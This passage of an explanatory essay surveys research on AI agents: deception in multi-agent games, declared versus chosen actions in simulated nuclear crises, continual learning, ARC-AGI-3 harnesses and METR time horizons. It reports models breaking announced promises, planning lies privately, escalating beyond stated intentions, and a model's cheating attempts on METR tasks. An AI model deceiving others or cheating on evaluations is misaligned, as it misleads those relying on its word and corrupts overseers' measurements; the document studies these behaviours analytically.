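Players can use promises to influence each other, and researchers can measure whether they keep them. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and each group contained either copies of one model or a mix. In each round, an agent privately wrote a plan, announced an action to the others, and then privately chose its real action. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5.

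In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 points of enjoyment and 6 to the bill, but the diner pays only a fifth of that, or 1.2, and so gains 3.8 whatever the others order. If everyone orders the expensive dish, though, each ends up with 2 points instead of the 3 they would get if everyone ordered the cheap one. A diner's only reason to lie is to persuade the others to order cheaply.

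The table shows how often agents in groups of copies did something other than what they had announced:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol (go to a bar that may be crowded) | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons (share a lake's fish) | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (one must pay or all lose) | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
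| Public Goods (pay into a shared pool) | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. In most of the cases with the highest rates of broken announcements, the model had already written the lie in its private plan. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, GPT-5.2 and Llama had planned more than 96% of their broken announcements, but in the Volunteer's Dilemma GPT-5.2 had planned fewer than 5%.

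These lies achieved little. For ten rounds, copies of GPT-5.2 kept announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, although they barely trusted one another. Each earned exactly 2 points per round, the same as if they had announced their orders truthfully. Claude also lied in every case in the first round but in only 6% of cases in the second, while still ordering the expensive dish. Llama instead announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so each copy gave up 3.8 points that it could have had for itself, although the copies earned nearly 3 points each.

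Llama's play in El Farol is harder to defend. An agent that goes to the bar earns 10 points if at most two of the five agents go, and loses 5 if more do. Staying at home earns 0. The copies of Llama almost always announced that they would go and then stayed at home. They rated their trust in each other's announcements as very low, and after each round they saw that the bar had been empty. Any one of them could have earned 10 points by going, but their average score over all rounds was 0.01.

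In the Volunteer's Dilemma, all three models did worse than an agent that always volunteers, which gets 0 whatever the others do. An agent that doesn't volunteer gets 1 if somebody else does and loses 5 if nobody does. Playing against copies of themselves, GPT-5.2 averaged −0.73, Claude −1.39 and Llama −0.38. GPT-5.2 broke more of its announcements as the rounds went on. Shi and colleagues suggest from this that it learned to exploit volunteers, but its payoffs did not rise.

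The mixed groups give better evidence of strategising, because only the company changes. A single Claude with four Llamas in El Farol averaged 7.40 points per round when it announced first and 8.55 when it announced last. Since a visit earns at most 10, it must have gone to the bar in at least 74% and 85% of rounds. Among its own copies, the spread of its payoffs implies that it went only about half the time. Claude therefore went more often when its companions left the bar empty, which is a best response. (Shi and colleagues' discussion puts the payoff gaps between models in this game below 0.40, but their full results show gaps of more than 8 points.)

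Llama scored poorly in the Diner's Dilemma when the other players were all GPT-5.2s or all Claudes. It averaged 0.82 points with four GPT-5.2s, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 with four Claudes, which averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding. That would explain why Llama did worse when it announced last, since it then saw more promises before choosing. But it doesn't fit the results from all-Llama groups, where each Llama saw the others announce the expensive dish and still ordered the cheap one.

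Llama did not follow a fixed routine either. Its payoffs imply that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude, compared with nearly all rounds when it played with copies of itself. It adjusted to the other players in the right direction, but not enough.

These differences can't be put down to RL, because the study doesn't compare any of the models before and after it.

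### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a richer setting with more room for bluffing. In each of 21 games, two models played the leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, declared an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models were given only descriptions of the options, while Payne analysed the results using a numerical scale that reached 1,000. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more extreme one and notified only that side.

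Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. Leaving out the games between copies, the models won:

| Model | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a deadline approached. That makes strategic sense, since a reputation for restraint is worth less when there are few turns left to use it. But the sample is small, and Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could have contributed.

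Claude's record looks more like deliberate deception. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its declared intentions 84% of the time. Once a crisis reached nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had declared. Claude might have been building trust in order to exploit it when the stakes rose, but it would have left the same record if it had meant what it declared and then overreacted under pressure. A researcher could test this by hiding the declarations from the opponent, since a player that understates its intentions in order to mislead would then have no reason to keep doing so.

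The most dramatic case is weaker evidence than it first appears. In a game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 was restrained for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for not following through. By his account of the final turn, however, the model declared an attack at level 725 and chose exactly that level, so its declaration was accurate and its opponent did not believe it. An accident then raised the attack to all-out war. In some footnotes, Payne writes instead that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war in this game and one other, which contradicts his main text.

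The models also predicted their rivals' actions. Claude's forecasts in open-ended games missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Forecasts are better evidence than confident talk about an opponent's psychology, because they can be proved wrong. But they would show insight only if they beat a simple rule, such as assuming that the rival will repeat its last move.

The list of actions included eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing badly.

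### Does the stated intention explain the behaviour?

The private plans in both studies sound like scheming. But as in the blackmail case described earlier, a model could reproduce such language from its pretraining text without using it to choose an action.

The close match between plan and action in *When Agents Lie* doesn't settle this, because the software showed each agent its own plan again before it made its announcement and before it acted. A model that was only keeping its text consistent would also have followed the plan. The instructions also described a "strategic game" and asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which could prompt it to say one thing and do another. Shi and colleagues call the plans self-reports and caution that they may not reflect the computation behind the choice.

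Lies that achieve nothing help distinguish imitation from strategy. A strategist lies to change what others do and stops when nobody believes the lies, while someone copying a strategist's manner may lie anyway. Llama's empty bar and GPT-5.2's ten rounds of unbelieved promises fit imitation, or at least habit, better than strategy. Claude's frequent visits to a bar that Llamas avoided fit strategy better, because Claude could not have learned from a stock story about bluffing which companions would stay at home.

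In the crisis games, the models' stated reasoning sometimes had no visible effect on their choices. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation and, in the same turn, escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear attack. Gemini wrote that a rival's empty threats might hide a real strike, then predicted restraint and lost to the strike. Payne compares this with people who see a danger and fail to act on it. The same thing would happen if the models included warnings because such analyses usually do, and chose their actions on other grounds. Even GPT-5.2's response to deadlines could be an imitation of fiction, where a countdown tends to end in a climax.

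Cicero is the only system here whose intentions researchers changed to test the effect. When they gave its language model a different set of planned moves for the same position, it wrote different messages that fitted the new plan. The messages changed because Meta had built and trained the model to take its intentions from a separate planner.

A similar experiment on a general model would replace its private plan just before the final choice. If the model followed any plan it was given, even an obviously losing one, the plan would be helping to cause its action, but the model would be continuing a text more than playing a game. A model that strategises should follow a planted plan when it is good and abandon it when the other players' behaviour makes it bad.

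## Do they learn while they work?

In the bar game, Claude went out more often when the other players were Llama models that stayed at home. Its weights stayed the same throughout the ten rounds, but the text it received included a record of earlier rounds, and its choices changed as that record grew. Sutton would deny that this counts as learning. The question is easier to judge once it is clear where a system stores what it has found out.

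### Context, notes and weights

Suppose the agent that is booking the weekend in Lisbon gets an error message and discovers that the airline's website wants the month before the day. The message may simply stay in the model's context, which is all the text the model receives at each step. The model then chooses its next action with probability

π(aₜ | hₜ; θ)

where aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is the history up to that step, and θ is the weights. The history grows and the weights don't, so this is a fixed policy conditioned on a longer and longer history. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) extends this to repeated attempts, where the history lists earlier attempts with the reward that each one earned.

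The agent could also write a note, such as "enter the month first", for the harness to save and show the model on its next booking. If m stands for the saved notes, the policy becomes π(aₜ | m, hₜ; θ), still with the same weights. Or a training program could change the weights themselves:

θ′ = θ + η · g

Here g is the direction of change that the program calculates from the experience, and η is a small step size. The updated model no longer needs the reminder.

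| Where the lesson is stored | When it can first help | What survives the end of the session |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The next step | Nothing, unless the harness saves the conversation |
| Notes | The next attempt | The notes, until something deletes or overwrites them |
| Weights | After the next update, which may take seconds or hours | The new weights, if the developer keeps them |

A change to a model's weights can be as short-lived as a conversation, because developers don't always keep it. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a method from ByteDance and Peking University that adjusts part of the network while the model is in use. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared this method with seven others, using a version that undid the adjustment after every input.

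### Training a model to use its first attempt

Pretraining alone gives language models some ability to pick up a pattern from examples in their context. An agent also has to look for useful examples, and ordinary RL does little to encourage this. It scores each attempt separately, so a failed attempt gets no extra reward for revealing how the game works.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed what an early attempt is worth. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at a task. After each failure the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and this goes into the context of the next attempt along with the record of play. Leaving out a second discount that applies within each attempt, training maximises

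J(θ) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ ]

where R₀, R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the three attempts and γ is 0.6. Actions in the first attempt therefore get some of the credit for a later success.

In a simplified case, an agent has two attempts at a task. A cautious first attempt succeeds 40% of the time but teaches the agent little, so after a failure the second attempt succeeds only 10% of the time. An exploratory first attempt succeeds 20% of the time, but after a failure the second succeeds 80% of the time. Ordinary RL compares 0.4 with 0.2 and favours caution. LaMer's objective also counts success on the second attempt, weighted by 0.6. Caution then scores 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.44 and exploration scores 0.2 + 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.58, so the objective favours exploring first and using what the agent learned on the second attempt.

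Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on Sokoban, Minesweeper and Webshop, a simulated online shop. The ordinary RL in this table is Group-in-Group Policy Optimization, the strongest of the four RL methods they compared:

| Task | Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | None, with reflection | 6.4% | 9.8% | 12.1% |
| Sokoban | Ordinary RL | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
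| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | None, with reflection | 5.5% | 7.2% | 9.8% |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary RL | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | None, with reflection | 2.7% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Webshop | Ordinary RL | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

Ordinary RL made the model far better at these tasks, but a second or third attempt then added almost nothing. So ordinary RL improved the model's skill here without producing much of the real-time learning that some claim for it. Rewarding the model across attempts made the later attempts useful, but it lowered the first-attempt score in Minesweeper and Webshop and roughly doubled the training time.

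Part of the rise could be luck. If LaMer's model had a 44.1% chance of solving each Minesweeper board on any attempt, and its attempts were independent, it would solve 82.5% of boards within three attempts, more than the 74.4% it did solve. Boards differ in difficulty, so the gain from luck would be smaller in practice. But the model's attempts were also more varied than those of the model trained with ordinary RL, and variety alone raises the chance that one of them succeeds.

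The contents of the memory are better evidence. With three attempts at each Sokoban puzzle, agents that kept only their reflections solved 56.4% of the puzzles, compared with 34.8% for agents that kept only the raw record. The habit also transferred to some extent. In a simulated household, models trained on four kinds of chore then attempted a fifth, cooling an object and putting it away. LaMer's model completed 81.0% of these tasks, and the model trained with ordinary RL completed 58.1%.

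*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to games against opponents. The reward for each game is the improvement in score over the previous one. These improvements add up to the score of the last game, so the model can lose early games while learning how the other player plays, without reducing its total reward. It trained against a pool of opponents without being told which one it faced. In noughts and crosses against a search program, it scored 67.2% by the final game, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for ordinary RL.

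Their other results are less informative. The trained model reached the theoretical maximum of 65.6% in Kuhn poker, but the same model scored 64.8% without training. In Webshop, success rose from 66.4% on the first attempt to 100% by the fifth, but these are pass@k scores, which count a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds. If all tasks were equally hard, a model with a 66.4% success rate would solve 99.6% of them within five independent attempts, without any learning.

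### A rule book and a playbook

Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, built an agent that keeps what it has learned in two documents. The rule book describes how the game works, and the playbook gives advice on how to win. During a game, the model reads both, predicts in words what each possible move would lead to, and picks the move with the best predicted result. Between games, it reviews the record of play and revises the documents. The researchers set it to revise the rule book once every five games.

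The rule book starts empty, and the prompt lists only the available actions. The agent earns 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. It reached a success rate of 54% in Minesweeper on a five-by-five board with three mines, 84% in Sokoban with one box, and 97% in Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole. An untrained copy of the model, given the true rules, reached 26% in Minesweeper and 79% in Frozen Lake.

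The rule book can't account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also trained the model's weights with GRPO as it played. But it did matter. Without a rule book, success in Minesweeper hardly rose. With one that the model wrote once and never revised, success rose at first and then fell.

The researchers then froze the model's weights and switched to a different game, so that only its notes could change. A model trained on Frozen Lake reached a 46.9% success rate in Minesweeper, improving as it revised its notes. Training on Frozen Lake had probably made it better at reasoning about grids in general, which would explain part of its lead over the untrained model, but the improvement during play came from the notes.

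A rule book can also contain mistakes that the agent keeps rereading. The Minesweeper rule book says that a won board has no hidden squares left, although the squares with mines stay hidden. It gives the correct winning condition a few lines later. All three games are also well known, so a model may have learned their rules in pretraining even if its prompt doesn't include them.

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on sequences of related tasks and measured how much each system gained from experience. Leaving past experience in the context worked better than using systems built to manage memory. The agents often drew too much from their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had found out.

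### Changing the weights during use

People rarely mark a model's answers while it is in use, so a program that updates the weights needs another source of reward. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, mention test-time RL, a 2025 method by Zuo and colleagues that uses majority voting. The model answers the same question many times, and the program rewards the answers that match the most common one. This helps when the most common answer is usually right. If six of ten attempts give the same wrong answer, the update makes that answer more likely.

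SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), a 2025 method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a model write its own training material. Given a new text, the model might list what follows from it, and a program then trains the model's weights on that list. RL rewards material that makes the updated model better at answering questions. Learning from a text therefore takes at least as long as writing the material and training on it.

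Other methods update the model's weights during a task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, trained agents on the text of the task they were working on. This raised success by up to 5.0 percentage points in the simulated household and 4.9 in software repair, but used up to 1.9 times the usual computing resources. A stuck agent repeats itself, and training on that text can entrench the problem, so their method reduces the influence of repeated phrases. The gains came mainly where the model was already competent but drifted during long tasks. The researchers conclude that the updates mostly preserved existing skills and taught few new ones.

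The clearest commercial example comes from Cursor, which now trains Composer, its programming agent, with a method similar to the batch training of its autocomplete model described earlier. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result for signs of decline, and releases it if the tests go well. Feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit, and the whole cycle takes about five hours.

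In a trial comparing versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, and the company that sells the product measured them. The loop counts as learning in real time, and the improvement outlasts the session. But Javed's criticism of the autocomplete model applies here too. A programmer who wants Composer to retain a particular correction would do better to put it in a note.

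### The same experience in context or in weights

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared these approaches using Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four environments. The tasks involved repairing one software library, organising files through a set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and fixing queries to one financial database. The model attempted the tasks in each environment one after another, in five different orders.

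The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored them before it could learn anything from that task. Any gain therefore had to come from earlier tasks. As a control, another copy of the model started afresh every time. The context method in this table keeps successful attempts in view until the space runs out, and the weight method is GRPO applied to a small set of added weights:

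| Environment | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Files and apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

This is stronger evidence of learning than rising success over repeated attempts at one puzzle, because the control rules out luck. Most of the gain came without any change to the weights. The exception was the database environment, where the two methods had almost the same results. It had 44 tasks, while the others had 21 or 22, so weight updates may need more experience before they help.

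Using both methods raised the average by only 2.2 points over context alone, which is small relative to the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3, but adding GRPO raised the average under all four ways of managing the context. Another way of updating the weights, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, lowered the average from 28.8% to 27.1% when used alone.

Judging by the record of what the agents did, GRPO seems to have improved how they used their experience more than it stored the experience itself. With past attempts in their context, agents stopped looking up things they had already seen, such as the app instructions, but they also began to skip checks that each new task needed. In one sequence of database tasks, none of the 16 attempts at the last task tested a query before submitting an answer. Adding GRPO restored the checks without bringing back the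 needless lookups.

The agent's results also depended on which attempts it kept. It averaged 49.4% when it kept only successes, and 43.5% when it kept the best attempt from each round, even a failed one. This fits the main claim of *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*, that a model shown its raw attempts and their rewards behaves more like an imitator than like an RL system, because an imitator will copy the failures it is shown. On the software library, however, including failures helped slightly, perhaps because a failed repair still shows where things are in the code.

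All these agents received a grader's verdict after each attempt, which most real work doesn't provide.

### Forgetting

A network stores all its knowledge and skills in the same weights, so an update that improves one skill can damage another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It is a main reason developers normally freeze a model before release and test any later version before shipping it.

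Learning stored in written notes can be lost too. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* adapted an 8-billion-weight Qwen model to tool use, then financial questions, then biology. One of the methods, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. It raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage because the instructions had been rewritten for biology.

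A form of self-distillation, which trains the new model partly to match its own earlier version, preserved skills best. It was the only one of the eight methods to finish all three subjects at or above its starting scores. But methods of this kind struggled to update facts that had changed in Wikipedia from one month to the next, a task at which GRPO did best. A system that learns continually has to give up outdated beliefs as well as keep good ones, and training it to match its earlier version makes outdated beliefs harder to give up.

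### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The experiments so far use tasks whose general form may have appeared in the model's pretraining data. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is designed to avoid this. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes it, the player sees grids of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of inputs. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the inputs do or what completes a level. Later levels add new elements to the same mechanics, so the player has to carry over what worked and revise it.

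The score rewards learning quickly. According to *VISTA* (2026), a completed level earns full credit if the player uses no more actions than a first-time human player, and less if it uses more. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public were tested, and that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

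Although people can solve all of the games, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, called them the only unsaturated test of general agentic intelligence. When the games launched, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, under the scoring that ARC Prize adopted in April. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

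### What the harness carries forward

Two months earlier, OpenAI had looked into why its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly at these games, and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 screens of 4,096 squares each.

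OpenAI then kept the model's reasoning and had it summarise long conversations instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later tested Astra itself under both setups. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

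| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model is the same in both columns and only its access to its own past differs, so this is close to the control needed to support a claim of learning. Better access raised the score by at least 35 points at every setting. Most of what Astra learns about a game must therefore be in the context, and is lost with it.

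The bottom row is the most surprising because the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning switched off, when there should have been no hidden reasoning to preserve. If the setting really does turn reasoning off, most of that gain came from the way the adapter keeps and condenses the record of play. ARC Prize can't confirm this because it can't see what the preserved state contains. Part of the gap may also arise because OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and the Standard harness removes it.

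The weights matter too, because they determine how well a model uses what it remembers. Scores on the Standard harness rose sharply, from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from the other harness. It isn't known how much of the rise on the Standard harness is due to RL, because OpenAI hasn't published a version of Astra without it.

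At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. It wrote notes on objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to moving parts. A third harness let it run code, and it wrote a small program for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened on screen.

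In the maze, Astra learned a model of how its world worked and then planned with it, without being given the rules. This bears on Sutton's complaint that no system does both. Sutton could reply that the model was a program written for one game, and that the network learned nothing from it. Javed's narrower demand, that a system plan with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is harder to assess, because any network trained on human text already has the ideas of patrols and combat.

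ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of artificial general intelligence, and that the games are predictable and closed-ended, unlike the real world. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026) reports that well-designed harnesses now bring models close to the maximum score on the public games. It calls for new games that contradict familiar expectations and require players to build up evidence over time.

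### Must a system keep learning from its own experience?

Sutton sees the phrase "continual learning" as a sign that the field has gone wrong. "All learning is continual," he says in the Sequoia Capital podcast. He and Javed base their argument on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so what an agent has learned is only an approximation, which it has to keep correcting wherever it happens to be. They argue that a bigger training set doesn't remove the problem, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, made a related argument that human data can improve AI only up to a point and that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience.

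*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets a strict standard for learning while working. A system should learn throughout a single uninterrupted run, with no resets and no signal when one task ends and another begins. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet this standard, because the harness reports which level the player is on. Composer comes closer in one respect, since its weights keep changing while people use it, but it learns in batches between releases.

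The reply is that a frozen network with a long context and good notes may be enough. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, argues that a system's abilities now build up outside the weights as well as inside them, including in the harness. The evidence above gives this view considerable support. Context produced larger gains than weight updates in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, and it was enough for Astra to learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. Storing lessons outside the weights also has practical advantages: a lesson takes effect at once, a person can read and correct it, and it can belong to one user.

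But these successes came in small settings, where a game lasts a few levels and the longest stream in the comparison had 44 tasks. Context is limited, so as experience accumulates, a person or program has to choose what to discard before knowing what will matter. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an online test of following adversarial instructions in which updating the weights worked better than relying on context. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-only methods fall short in most of the settings it tested.

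Changing a model's weights can make it forget what it learned before, and this problem is unsolved. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop. The algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used units so that a network can still learn new things. That isn't the same as protecting old knowledge, and nobody has shown that the algorithm works in a language model of commercial size.

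No one has yet run the test that would show which side is right. It would need a series of tasks too long to fit in any context window, in which lessons from the first month still matter in the twelfth. It would also need to compare a model that updates its weights as it works with a control that keeps good notes but never changes its weights.

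## Does the planning hold up over long tasks?

In the competition planning tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote each plan in full before anything could go wrong. Agents rarely work that way. Commands fail and results are unexpected during a long job, so an agent has to remember its goal, track what it has done and change its plan as it works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made the best-known attempt to measure how long a job agents can manage. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

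### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

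Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length for a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. As before, σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%.

In a March post, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. The post's figures imply that its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes. A curve with a β of 0.6 fits both points:

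| Time a person needs | Chance of success on this curve |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on every 12-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

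### From minutes to a working week

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
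| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The first five rows come from a table that METR (2026) published in January. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at half that, though Cotra doesn't take the exact number literally.

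In early March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which had penalised steep curves and so inflated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes it, but the January figures don't. A 20% cut would still leave Opus 4.5's horizon above four hours, and the confidence intervals are much wider than a 20% change.

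The trend is more certain than any single horizon. In January METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. In a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that treating the human completion times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when people's failed attempts were taken into account, because a task that some people fail is probably longer than the successful times suggest.

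The faster growth since 2024 coincides with the spread of reasoning models. But pretraining and harnesses also changed in those years, so the timing can't show that RL caused it.

The longest horizons are estimated from few tasks. METR's January collection had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, and no task was longer than 30 hours. About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes.

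Newer models are too capable for the collection of tasks to measure reliably. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted the model's cheating attempts as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure robust.

METR updated its measurements in November with a new collection of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

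### Small errors and repairs

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result. The chance of finishing correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. Now suppose the agent notices and repairs a share c of its errors. Only the others do damage, so the chance of success over n steps becomes

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − c))ⁿ

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps |
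|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| Half | 61% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

Repairing errors can matter more than a good first plan. In the 100-step job, an agent that repairs half its errors succeeds 61% of the time. Without repairs, a plan that saved 20 steps would raise success only from 37% to 45%, and the agent would have to finish the job in ten steps to reach 90%. Repairs take extra steps, but these lower the chance of success only slightly when errors are rare. For an agent that repairs 90% of its errors, ten extra steps lower it by about one percentage point.

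The first plan matters most when the agent can't undo an error, as with the non-refundable flight. Repairing a plan also involves planning, because the agent has to recognise that the old plan no longer leads to the goal and make a new one from where it is.

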